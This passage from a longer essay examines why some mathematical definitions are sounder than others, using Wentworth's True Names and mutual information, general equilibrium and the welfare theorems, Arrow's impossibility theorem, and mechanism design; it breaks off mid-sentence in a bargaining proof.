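In *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, John Wentworth tells a fictional story about engineers who need to measure how much information one variable contains about another. The statistician Karl Pearson suggests the square of the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. This measure has some sensible properties, since it is symmetric, it is zero if neither variable contains information about the other, and it is one only if each determines the other. The engineers then build a military communication system in which the signal outsiders can see has zero correlation with the secret message, but the enemy still reads the messages.

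A signal can be uncorrelated with a message and still reveal information about it. Suppose the message X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an eavesdropper sees the signal Y = X². X averages zero, and so does XY, which is X³. The average of XY therefore equals the average of X times the average of Y, which means the correlation is zero. Yet if Y = 0, the eavesdropper knows the message is 0, and if Y = 1, the eavesdropper can rule out 0.

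Claude Shannon's measure, mutual information, does register the leak. It is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the entropy of the message and H(X | Y) is the average entropy that remains for someone who sees Y. With three equally likely messages, H(X) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. One third of the time the eavesdropper sees Y = 0 and no uncertainty remains. Two thirds of the time Y is 1, which leaves two equally likely messages, or 1 bit. H(X | Y) is therefore about 0.67 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. This is also the average number of bits that a sender would save if the recipient already had Y. As lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University point out, mutual information is zero only when the two variables are independent.

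The engineers needed a value of zero to guarantee that there is no information, but the list of sensible properties left this out. They could patch the old measure by also requiring X² to be uncorrelated with Y, which would catch this leak, and then add further functions. But each patch only covers the kinds of leaks somebody has thought of.

Squared correlation is ad hoc because the reasons for choosing it support other formulas equally well. Its own square, for example, has all three properties. The measure behind the scandal of deduction, −log₂ p for an event of probability p, has stronger support. We expect an event that is sure to happen to carry no information, less probable events to carry more, and the information from independent events to add up. The formula 1 − p meets the first two requirements but not the third, since it gives ½ for one coin landing heads and ¾, instead of 1,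 for two coins both landing heads. Only multiples of −log p meet all three, and counting one coin toss as one bit fixes the multiple.

If several formulas meet every requirement we can state for a concept, they will disagree in some new case, and we have no reason to trust the one we happened to choose. A formula that is the only one to meet the requirements involves no arbitrary choices beyond them, so it can depart from the concept only if a requirement is wrong, and we can then look for the mistake.

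When a commenter asked why there should be only one right formula, Wentworth answered that the arguments may specify a set of formulas, as an equation can specify a sphere instead of a point, provided that the set matches the intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap's method has no single correct result, and different explications of one concept can coexist. The two views are easier to reconcile if we first decide what the definition is for. For example, "confirm" has no unique definition, but we have little choice in how to define "raises the probability of."

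### True Names

Wentworth uses "True Name" for a mathematical formulation that keeps working when someone optimizes hard against it. His main example is mutual information. Defining zero information as zero correlation may work in ordinary cases, but an adversary will search for variables that are uncorrelated and still carry information about each other. He thinks aligning very capable AI systems will require equally robust formulations of concepts such as goals and optimization.

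Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, mostly agreed, but thought robustness results from finding a True Name and isn't what makes something a True Name. Similarly, an object with inertia is hard to push, but "hard to push" is not the definition of inertia. Wentworth accepted this and added that robustness might still be a sufficient condition for being a True Name.

Other commenters doubted the example. One pointed out that nobody can confirm from a finite sample that mutual information is zero. If two independent coins both happen to land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from those tosses is 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. Wentworth replied that engineers can design for nearly zero mutual information without being able to measure it in general, just as programmers can avoid infinite loops even though no procedure can detect all of them.

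A second objection is more damaging to Wentworth's version of the story. Suppose a secret key is a random bit, a leaked radio signal is another, independent random bit, and a device uses extra electricity exactly when the two differ. The radio signal and the electricity use each have zero mutual information with the key, but an adversary who observes both can work out the key. The definition of mutual information gives the right answer of 1 bit if we treat the two observations as a single variable. A True Name rules out unforeseen ways of exploiting a known channel, but the engineers still have to work out what the adversary can observe.

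Commenters also asked whether concepts like human values have True Names, since people's preferences come from a lifetime of experience and often conflict. Wentworth answered that a subject tends to look messy until someone finds the right formulation, and that he had made the mistake of thinking biology was inherently messy. His answer is a reason to keep looking for a formulation of human values, but it is little evidence that one exists.

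### Independent definitions that agree

A definition gains support when people who start from different ideas arrive at equivalent definitions. In the 1930s, several logicians tried to define which functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church used a notation for functions called the lambda calculus. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. These definitions look very different, but Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that they pick out the same functions. That agreement would have been very unlikely if each definition had depended on arbitrary choices.

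Gödel remained unconvinced after the first two definitions turned out to be equivalent. He changed his mind because of Turing's paper, which argued directly from what a person with pencil and paper can do, including the fact that they can take in only a limited number of symbols at a time. Definitions can agree because they share a mistake, so we also need an argument that connects at least one of them to the original concept. Agreement is also weak evidence if one definition restates the other. For example, Virgo and colleagues obtained the doorstop's "beliefs" by reinterpreting the sets they had started from.

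Mutual information passes a similar test. In 1956 John Kelly, also at Bell Labs, considered a gambler with inside information. Suppose the gambler bets on X from the earlier example at fair odds, so that a winning dollar returns three. Without information, the gambler can expect no long-run growth. Someone who sees Y = 0 can bet everything on 0 and triple the money. Someone who sees Y = 1 can split the money equally between −1 and 1 and always get back 1.5 times the stake. On average, the money doubles 0.92 times per bet, which equals the mutual information, even though the gambler isn't sending a message to anyone.

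### When to formalize

adamShimi, who had warned that deconfusion matters more than formalization, later described two traps for people with a mathematical background. The first is to rush to a formula because informal argument feels insecure, and then to study the formula instead of the idea. adamShimi admitted to having done this in a post on what it means for a system to be directed at goals. Wentworth pointed out the problem, and their discussion led him to write his post on ad hoc definitions.

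The second trap is to judge a definition by its sophistication, elegance or generality, as mathematicians would. In adamShimi's experience, clearing up a confusion usually takes only basic objects such as graphs and probabilities, and an elegant definition that leaves out something crucial is worse than a clumsy one that includes it. If every case of interest involves ordinary space, we don't need to find the most abstract kind of space in which the result still holds. This agrees with Carnap's decision to put simplicity last.

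adamShimi gave the opposite advice to people from philosophy and from social sciences other than economics. They are already suspicious of formulas, and would benefit from building more simple models. That seems right, given how long the two meanings of "confirm" went unseparated.

Wentworth begins with one application of a concept and formalizes only what that application needs. He then repeats this for other applications and tries to unify the results. He generally expects to need at least three, and picks ones that feel as different as possible. The engineers in his story adopted squared correlation with only one use in mind, and they didn't check the formula even against that. Sending messages, keeping secrets and placing bets would have been a better set of uses to work from, because a formula that suits all three is much less likely to be wrong for a fourth.

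## Hidden assumptions: general equilibrium theory

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people who invest for their own gain are often "led by an invisible hand" to benefit society. Later economists generalized this remark into the claim that self-interested trade serves the common good. The simplest argument for it is that two people trade only if both expect to gain, so trade should continue until nobody can gain any more.

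This argument fails even in a very small economy. Ann has an apple and wants bread, Bob has bread and wants cheese, and Carla has cheese and wants an apple. No two of them can swap and both get what they want, although a three-way exchange would satisfy everyone. Prices solve the problem, because if each item costs $1, all three can sell what they have and buy what they want without knowing what the others want. But with millions of people and goods, it isn't obvious that any list of prices would let everyone buy and sell what they plan to.

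Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn thought most people new to the subject would expect a market economy to be chaotic. In the preface to *General Competitive Analysis* (1971), they wrote that because so many people believed the opposite, economists should ask of this belief "not only whether it is true, but whether it could be true". *Kenneth Arrow & Frank Hahn put Smith's theory of the market in perspective* (Weintraub, 2011) reproduces the preface.

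### The first welfare theorem

General equilibrium theory studies all markets at once. Léon Walras founded it in the 1870s by writing down equations for supply and demand in every market, but he had no conclusive argument that the equations had a solution. In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1954), Arrow and Debreu proved that a solution exists under certain assumptions. Lionel McKenzie published a separate proof the same year.

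In their model, consumers own goods, shares in firms and their own labor, and everyone takes prices as given. An equilibrium consists of prices and a plan for every consumer and firm that together meet three conditions. Each consumer chooses the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Each firm chooses its most profitable plan. Demand does not exceed supply for any good, and any good with supply left over has a price of zero.

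An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. This is a weak standard. *The Late and Tragic Triumph of an Economic Myth* (Vilks, 2026) gives the example of one selfish person who has all the pie while everyone else starves. This outcome is efficient because any sharing would leave that person with less.

The first welfare theorem is that every equilibrium is efficient. Arrow and Debreu independently found the modern proof in 1951. Geanakoplos writes in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium* that earlier proofs relied on calculus and assumed that everyone consumes some of every good. During a talk about housing, Arrow noticed that this assumption is false, because most people live in one kind of house and consume none of the others.

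To prove the theorem, we suppose an equilibrium is inefficient, so that some feasible alternative makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. We then value everything at the equilibrium prices.

1. Anyone who is better off in the alternative gets a bundle that costs more than their income, because otherwise they would have bought it. This step assumes that everything they care about is in the bundle and has a price.
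2. Anyone who is equally well off gets a bundle that costs at least their income. If it cost less, they could have afforded a slightly larger one that they liked better than what they chose. This step assumes that people always want a little more of something.
3. The new bundles therefore cost more in total than everyone's combined income. This step assumes that everyone faces the same prices, since otherwise there would be no single total to compare.
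4. But no feasible alternative can supply goods worth more than everyone's combined income. That income is the value of what people owned at the start plus the firms' profits, and the firms have already made their profits as large as they can at these prices.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the equilibrium must be efficient.

The proof is about as short as the proof that more options never hurt, but it does more than rename the claim. The definition of equilibrium covers only what individuals choose at given prices, while efficiency requires comparing the outcome with every feasible alternative, including ones that would require millions of people to cooperate.

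The steps also separate assumptions that the informal argument treated as one. Geanakoplos states a weaker version of the theorem, that no alternative makes everyone better off, and proving it doesn't require step 2 or its assumption. Step 3 explains why different prices for different people cause waste. If Ann pays $2 for a loaf and $1 for an apple while Bob pays the reverse, she values a loaf at two apples and he values an apple at two loaves. They would both gain if she gave him an apple for a loaf, but neither has a reason to buy more at their own prices.

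### Smoke without a price

Suppose a factory gains 10 by running, its smoke costs a neighbor 15, and smoke has no price. The factory runs, and society loses 5. If the factory shut down and the neighbor paid it 12, the factory would be 2 better off and the neighbor 3 better off.

The proof fails here at step 1. Stopping the smoke would make the neighbor better off without adding anything to their shopping, so the better outcome need not cost them more than their income. Arrow and Debreu's notation already excludes such cases, because it writes a consumer's satisfaction as uᵢ(xᵢ), which depends only on that consumer's own bundle xᵢ. The lone chooser's payoff u(a) left out the rival's response in the same way. Vilks counts the absence of such outside effects among the model's implicit assumptions, along with the assumption that buyers know the quality of what they buy.

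In 1969 Arrow showed how to include smoke in the model by treating its effect on each person as a separate commodity with its own price. If the factory had to buy the neighbor's permission at a price between 10 and 15, it would choose to shut down. Economists could therefore describe pollution as a missing market, which suggests creating that market as a remedy. But the new market has one buyer and one seller, and neither has much reason to take the price as given. They again face Schelling's bargaining problem, and each may also lie about how much the smoke matters to them.

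People often avoid this difficulty by invoking the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining is costless, people will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal rights. *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated* (Blaug, 2007) calls this a tautology in a world without bargaining costs. If "costless" means that nothing prevents people from agreeing on an efficient outcome, the theorem only renames its assumption. The judge Richard Posner gave it some content by restating it as a testable hypothesis that when bargaining costs are very low, who starts with the legal rights won't affect how people use property.

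Arrow and Debreu also assumed finite numbers of people and goods. Step 3 relies on this harmless-looking assumption when it adds up the costs. In 1958 Paul Samuelson studied economies in which new generations keep arriving. Suppose each generation has 8 loaves when young and 2 when old, bread doesn't keep, and a person's satisfaction is the product of what they eat in the two periods. The young would like to save, but the old won't be alive to repay them, so nobody trades and everyone's satisfaction is 16. If the young always gave 3 loaves to the old, everyone would eat 5 in each period and have a satisfaction of 25. The first old generation would gain too. Nobody loses because there is no last generation, which would have to give without receiving.

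The original outcome is still an equilibrium, at prices that quadruple every period. At these prices the total value of the bread is infinite, so comparing total cost with total income in steps 3 and 4 no longer yields a contradiction.

### Whether an equilibrium exists

The first welfare theorem would be useless if no economy had an equilibrium. Here is a simplified version of the existence proof. Scale the prices so that they add up to 1, and let zₕ be the excess demand for good h, meaning demand minus supply. Raise the price of every good in excess demand by the rule

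new pₕ = (pₕ + max(0, zₕ)) / (1 + M),

where M is the sum of max(0, zₖ) over all goods. If demand and supply change continuously with prices, a result in topology called Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. Suppose M were positive there. The goods with positive prices would then be exactly the goods in excess demand, so the total value of excess demand would be positive. But people spend exactly what they earn, which makes that value zero. M must therefore be zero, so no good is in excess demand.

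The proof depends on continuity, which economists usually derive from convexity. A set of production plans is convex if any mixture of two possible plans is also possible. Suppose a ferry crossing costs $12 and the boat holds four passengers. Two people want to cross, and each would pay up to $8. An operator who takes the fare as given offers no seats below $3, four seats above $3, and either none or four at exactly $3. The operator never offers exactly two seats, so there is no equilibrium. If the operator could run half a ferry for $6, a fare of $3 would be an equilibrium.

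None of the four steps of the earlier proof involves mixtures. Blaug lists both economies of scale and pollution as exceptions to the first welfare theorem, but they cause different problems. With smoke, an equilibrium exists and is wasteful, whereas in the ferry example the theorem remains true but there is no equilibrium for it to apply to. A real ferry operator would probably charge well above $3 and leave with two empty seats, which is sensible but means the operator isn't taking the price as given.

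The second welfare theorem runs in the opposite direction, stating that every efficient outcome is an equilibrium for some initial distribution of wealth. Its standard proof does need convexity. Running the ferry is efficient, since the two crossings are worth $16 and cost $12, but no redistribution produces a fare at which the operator would sell exactly two seats. The theorem is also hard to apply, because a government would have to base the transfers on personal facts that people have every reason to hide. Blaug reports that the economist William Baumol called the theorem a "fairy tale".

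The failure of convexity matters less in a large market. With 1,002 passengers and many ferries, a fare of $3 would fill 250 boats and leave two people on the dock, which is close enough to equilibrium for most purposes. Quiggin (2003) claimed that results like Arrow and Debreu's survive many other violations of their assumptions as long as economies of scale eventually run out, but admitted that this was a gross oversimplification. Quiggin gave spreading knowledge as an example of an activity where they may never run out. The theorem thus helps us see "where to look for problems".

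Arrow and Debreu's proof also revealed an easily overlooked condition. They assumed that everyone could survive on what they already own and still have some of every good left to sell, an assumption they called "clearly unrealistic". Without some such condition, a person's income might fall to zero just as the price of something they want does, and their demand could then jump. The underlying principle, they wrote, is that everyone must own something, or be able to do some work, that has a positive price in equilibrium. Their second existence theorem requires only that everyone can supply some useful kind of labor. McKenzie (1981), in *The Classical Theorem on Existence of Competitive Equilibrium*, later removed the assumption that everyone can survive without trading, but anyone who claims that markets provide for everyone still has to account for people who have nothing to sell.

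### Prices that never settle

Walras believed that prices would reach equilibrium by rising when demand exceeds supply and falling when supply exceeds demand. Arrow and Debreu had not addressed whether they would. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) gave a counterexample with three people and three goods. The first person owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. The second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. The markets clear only if all three prices are equal.

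Suppose the prices are 2, 1 and 1. The first person has an income of 2 and buys 2/3 of a unit each of goods 1 and 2. The second buys 1/2 each of goods 2 and 3, and the third buys 1/3 each of goods 3 and 1.

| | Price | Total demand | Supply | Price will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | stay the same |
| Good 2 | 1 | 7/6 | 1 | rise |
| Good 3 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | fall |

Good 1's price is twice its equilibrium level, but it doesn't move, because the high price makes the good's owner rich and the owner wants to keep a lot of it. The other two prices were equal, as they are in equilibrium, but now they diverge.

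Scarf proved that the prices circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it. If each price changes at a rate equal to its excess demand, the sum of the squared prices and the product of the three prices both stay constant. Here the squares sum to 6 and the product is 2. At equilibrium the three prices are equal, so each would have to be √2 for the squares to sum to 6, but their product would then be about 2.83 instead of 2.

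Scarf suggested three possible interpretations. The model might be realistic, and such cycles might even explain part of the business cycle. The rule for changing prices might be wrong. Or real people's tastes and possessions might not differ in the ways the example requires. Economists already knew that prices converge if all goods are "gross substitutes", meaning that a rise in the price of one good increases demand for every other. Scarf's example doesn't meet this condition, because the first person wants goods 1 and 2 together, like left and right shoes.

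Later work bears on the second interpretation. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), people traded in a laboratory market that reproduced Scarf's example. Average prices cycled or converged as the model predicted, and the cycles ran in the predicted direction. The cycles were therefore not merely a product of Scarf's equations, though the experiment doesn't show that actual economies behave this way. But Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that the same equilibrium can be stable under one rule for changing prices and unstable under another.

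Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu made the problem much more general in papers from 1972 to 1974. In the standard theory, total excess demand changes continuously with prices, stays the same if all prices double, and has a total value of zero. They showed that it need not have any other properties. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, any function with these three properties is the excess demand of some economy of ordinary consumers, except perhaps where a price is close to zero. Some economy therefore fits almost any pattern of price movements, including patterns with many equilibria or with no equilibrium that attracts nearby prices.

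Each consumer in such an economy is as rational as the theory requires. The problem arises when we add up their demands, because a price change makes some people richer and others poorer, and they spend their money differently. Under Scarf's third interpretation, the problem could be avoided if people were similar enough. But in 1986 Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved that the result still holds when everyone has the same tastes and owns goods in the same proportions, so that people differ only in how much they own. To guarantee stability, we need a further assumption, such as gross substitutes, that rationality does not justify.

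### Imperfect information

In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), Greenwald and Stiglitz argued that markets are normally inefficient when information is imperfect, and that inefficiency is not the isolated exception that the smoke example could suggest.

Suppose, for example, that a smoke detector costs $10 and reduces a household's expected fire losses by $15. Insurance covers 80% of losses, and insurers can't see who has a detector. A household that buys one saves only $3 of its own losses, so nobody buys one. The other $12 would lower premiums for everybody. If the government taxes each household $8 to fund an $8 subsidy for detectors, a detector costs the buyer $2 and everyone buys one. Each household pays $10 in total, saves $15, and comes out $5 ahead.

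The government in this example knows no more than the insurers do. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that when information is imperfect, there is almost always some tax or subsidy that would make everyone better off. Actual governments may not find or choose it. But many people had presumed from the first welfare theorem that competitive markets are normally efficient, and this result implies that efficiency is the special case.

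### Hahn's defense and its critics

Hahn accepted nearly all of these limitations and thought they made the theory valuable. In a 1973 lecture, he imagined arguing with someone who says we needn't worry about running out of natural resources because prices will ensure their proper use. Hahn replied that this person must be assuming the economy is in an Arrow-Debreu equilibrium, and that we can point out that it isn't. For example, such an equilibrium requires markets today for oil delivered decades from now, and hardly any exist.

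Hahn used the theory in this way in public debates. Milton Friedman had defined the "natural" rate of unemployment as the level that Walras's equations would produce once someone added the real imperfections of markets. *Economic theory in an imperfect world* (Backhouse, 2020) describes how Hahn and Robert Neild replied in *The Times* in 1980 that nobody could expect those equations to lead to full employment even without imperfections. Hahn also argued that money has no role in the Arrow-Debreu model, where people settle all their trades at once, so the model can't support conclusions about monetary policy. He was using economic analysis as Gilboa and colleagues recommend, to criticize an argument without making a forecast.

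Hahn's reply about natural resources goes slightly too far. The first welfare theorem shows that certain conditions are enough for efficiency, not that efficiency requires them. If the factory's smoke cost the neighbor only 5, running it would be efficient even though smoke had no price. When a condition fails, the believer in free markets can no longer use the theorem to show that the market is efficient, but showing that it is inefficient takes a further argument, like the comparison of 10 with 15. Healy (2003), in *Existence Theorems are Reductios*, made the same mistake, perhaps as a joke, by suggesting that general equilibrium can never occur because the assumptions are absurd.

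Friedman's allies argued instead that real markets are close enough to the ideal. Backhouse thinks this is partly why Hahn's criticism failed to persuade them. But the welfare theorems don't imply that an economy that nearly satisfies their assumptions is nearly efficient. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if an economy violates one condition for efficiency, meeting another may make things worse. For example, a polluting monopoly restricts its output to keep prices high, which also limits its pollution. Breaking it up would lower prices but increase pollution.

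Blaug objects that economists formalized the wrong claim. Smith used "competition" to mean rivalry between businesses, and he thought its benefit was growing national income. He didn't have the concept of an efficient allocation, or of firms too small to affect prices. Efficiency and growth can even conflict, as they do over patents. A patent lets an inventor charge high prices for something that others could make cheaply, which is inefficient today, but it may lead to more inventions. The first welfare theorem neither supports nor refutes Smith's claim about growth, although textbooks often present the theorem as a precise version of it.

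Kirman argued in 1989, in a paper subtitled "The Emperor Has No Clothes", that a theory compatible with almost any behavior of total demand explains very little about actual economies. This criticism is hard to answer, and Hahn doesn't really try to in his defense, because he valued the theory for understanding rather than prediction. Vilks goes further and argues that by about 1970 economic theory had refuted the idea of the invisible hand. That is too strong, for the same reason that Hahn's reply was. The theorists refuted only the belief that self-interest and competition are enough by themselves to guarantee an efficient outcome.

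Smith's readers could have worked out the problem with smoke from an example. Without mathematics, it would probably have been much harder to discover that efficiency doesn't depend on convexity, or that rational consumers can produce prices that cycle forever. Some economists still thought the second discovery unimportant. Vilks quotes Franklin Fisher's recollection that Friedman dismissed research on stability because "it is obvious that the economy is stable". Friedman may have been right, but then the economy's stability depends on something Arrow and Debreu didn't assume.

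## Plausible conditions that conflict: social choice and mechanism design

Markets let people with different tastes buy different things, but a town that can afford only one new building has to choose it for everyone. Suppose three residents rank the options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | library | pool | clinic |
| Bob | pool | clinic | library |
| Carla | clinic | library | pool |

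Ann and Carla prefer the library to the pool, Ann and Bob prefer the pool to the clinic, and Bob and Carla prefer the clinic to the library. Whatever the town builds, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785.

The town could hold two votes, but then the result depends on which two options the residents compare first. If they start with the library and the pool, the library wins and then loses to the clinic. If they start with the pool and the clinic, the pool wins and then loses to the library.

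Condorcet and others had studied the properties of particular rules, looking for one that avoids this. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, instead wrote down conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules met them.

### Arrow's theorem

A rule, in Arrow's sense, takes everyone's ranking of the options and produces a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

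- The rule works for any rankings that people might submit.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. Arrow named this condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

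Arrow proved in 1951 that if there are at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets every condition except the second.

The fifth condition is the hardest to grasp. The Borda count, which many clubs use, violates it. With four options, each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the last. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though no voter has changed whether they prefer A or B.

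Arrow's definition of a dictator can, oddly, include someone who only follows others. The encyclopedia gives the example of a committee of three with a conformist who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. He and that neighbor always form a majority, so he wins every majority vote and counts as a dictator. This trivial case doesn't undermine the theorem, because the first condition requires the rule to handle cases where his preferences differ from everyone else's.

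### The pivotal voter

The theorem has several short proofs. This one, from Geanakoplos (2005), *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, assumes every condition except the ban on dictators and shows that one voter must then be a dictator.

1. Suppose every voter ranks option b either first or last. Then the group must also rank b first or last. If it didn't, it would rank some option a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some option c. Now let every voter move c above a. They can do this without changing how they rank b against a or c, because b is at one end of every list. By independence, the group still ranks a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, so it ranks a at least as high as c. But everyone now prefers c to a, so the group must rank c above a, which is a contradiction.
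2. Start with b last on every list, so that the group ranks it last. Then move b to the top of one voter's list after another. Once b is first on every list, the group ranks it first, so at some voter b must leave the bottom of the group's ranking. By step 1, it goes straight to the top. Call this voter pivotal.
3. The pivotal voter dictates the group's choice between any other two options, a and c. Suppose she ranks a above b and b above c, while the others leave b where it was and rank a and c however they like. Everyone now ranks a against b as they did just before she moved b, when the group put b last, so by independence the group prefers a to b. Everyone ranks b against c as they did just after she moved b, when the group put b first, so the group prefers b to c. The group therefore prefers a to c, whatever the others think. By independence, it still does so if people move b somewhere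 else.
4. If we repeat the argument with c in place of b, we find a voter who dictates the choice between a and b. But the pivotal voter's move in step 2 changed how the group ranks a and b, and nobody except that dictator could have done this. They must be the same person.

The proof relies mostly on independence, which allows a group preference found with one set of ballots to be applied to another. Without it, step 1 can fail, as it does for the Borda count. Suppose one voter ranks the options b, a, c and another ranks them a, c, b. With 3, 2 and 1 points, a gets 5, b gets 4 and c gets 3, so b ends up in the middle although each voter put it at one end. If both voters move c above a, then c gets 5 and a gets 3, and b is still in the middle. The proof also needs the first condition, because it involves rearranging people's ballots freely.

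### Choosing which condition to give up

Until Arrow published his theorem in 1951, people looking for a fair way to combine preferences could hope that a clever enough rule would satisfy everybody, but afterwards they had to say which fairness conditions they would give up.

| Condition given up | A rule that meets the other four | The drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Any rankings allowed | Majority voting, for suitable rankings | It may cycle if people's rankings turn out differently |
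| Always a ranking | Majority voting | It may cycle |
| Unanimity | The same fixed ranking every time | It ignores what people want |
| No dictator | Copying one person's ranking | It ignores everyone else |
| Independence | The Borda count | Moving a third option can change the winner |

Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and his theorem does not determine which one to drop. Later work showed that some compromises achieve little. For example, we might require the group's strict preferences to be consistent, but not its ties. Allan Gibbard proved that every rule that meets this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions gives a veto to each member of some set of people.

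Arrow's framework also assumes that voters can submit only rankings, a condition missing from the list. If voters grade each option instead, ranking the options by median grade meets all five conditions, once they are restated for grades. This works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by grades such as "good" and "poor". In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had not covered grading.

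The most studied way to avoid the conflict is to restrict which rankings people may have. Suppose three bears must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa Bear likes it as hot as possible, Mama Bear likes it as cold as possible, and Baby Bear likes it warm but prefers hot to cold. If we arrange the options in a line from cold to hot, each bear has a favorite and likes the options less and less as we move away from it in either direction. Such preferences are called "single-peaked". In 1948 Duncan Black proved that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the favorite of the voter in the middle. Here, warm porridge beats both hot and cold by two votes to one.

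The town's residents have no such line, because the middle of three options on a line is never anyone's last choice, and each of the three buildings is somebody's last choice. Black's theorem therefore gives a boundary condition we can check before a vote. Voters choosing the size of a budget are likely to meet it, but voters choosing between a library, a pool and a clinic may well not.

### Was independence ever intuitive?

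Most of Arrow's conditions sound like things people already wanted from a fair rule, but critics have long doubted that independence does. Arrow defended it by imagining an election in which a candidate dies after the vote, and argued that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. But independence compares cases in which people have different preferences, and nobody's preferences change in Arrow's example. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two conditions.

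The name also makes the condition sound more reasonable than it is. Under independence, the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election could not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right. But it also could not depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader. As Gerry Mackie pointed out, Nader was on the ballot and was not irrelevant in any ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it surprising how little anyone has said to justify the condition.

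In *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin calls independence "unjustifiably strong". His weaker version lets the group, when ranking x and y, also consider how many options each voter places between them. The Borda count satisfies this version, so the impossibility disappears.

The best argument for independence, which Arrow didn't use, is that rules that violate it tend to reward dishonest voting. The voter who moved B to the bottom of the list may have done so dishonestly, to help A win. When someone raised this objection to Borda, he is said to have replied that his scheme was intended for honest people.

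Arrow's theorem establishes that five conditions conflict. Some writers have concluded from it that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, which goes beyond the mathematics. Few people would have thought of the fifth condition, independence, if asked what makes a vote fair. But the theorem is still far from a relabeling, because none of the conditions mentions the conclusion and each seems mild on its own. Even those who reject independence learned from the theorem how much that condition rules out.

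### Honesty as a condition

A voting rule depends on people's ballots, which may not match their preferences. Mechanism design is the study of rules for people who will say whatever serves them best. In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term "incentive compatibility" for rules that make honesty worthwhile. In the version used here, a mechanism is incentive-compatible if each person does best by reporting truthfully when everyone else does too.

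An ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, does not meet this condition. Suppose two bidders each have a private value for a painting, and each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Someone who bids their full value gains nothing by winning. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, each bids half their value. The auctioneer could instead ask for the bidders' true values and promise to bid half of those values for them. The same person would win and pay the same price, and both bidders would have reason to be honest.

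By the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any game, some incentive-compatible mechanism gives the same results. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) prove this in a few lines in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. Each person privately reports their value, and the mechanism works out what someone with that value would have done in the original equilibrium and carries out the result. If a person could gain by reporting a false value, they could also have gained in the original game by acting as if they had that value, so the original game wouldn't have been in equilibrium.

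The revelation principle is close to being true by definition. The new mechanism doesn't make anyone more honest in a sense that most people would care about, because it bluffs for them. But the principle is very useful for proving other things. Two people can haggle with any number of offers, threats and deadlines, so nobody could examine every procedure. The principle lets us consider only mechanisms in which both report their values once. If no truthful mechanism can achieve a result, no institution can.

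The principle depends on people reaching an equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who think only a few steps ahead and may have wrong beliefs about each other. The choice of mechanism affects how wrong those beliefs are, so considering only truthful mechanisms may leave out useful ones.

### Why bargaining fails

Schelling's seller knew exactly how much the buyer would pay. Suppose instead that a seller would lose c by giving up an object, a buyer values it at v, and each knows only their own figure. Each considers the other's figure equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both would gain from trading at some price whenever v is greater than c. This happens half the time, and v then exceeds c by 1/3 on average, so trading in every such case would create an average gain of 1/6 across all cases.

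Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can achieve this while also making honesty worthwhile, ensuring that nobody expects to lose by taking part, and using no outside money. We can see why by using these figures to add up the payments needed to keep people honest.

If trade takes place whenever v is greater than c, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + ε, could report v and get the same deal, but would gain ε more from each trade, or εv more on average. To keep this buyer honest, the mechanism must let them expect at least εv more than the buyer with value v. Adding up these increases from 0 gives a buyer with value v an expected gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives the seller at least 1/6. Together they must expect at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so someone else would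 have to pay the other 1/6.

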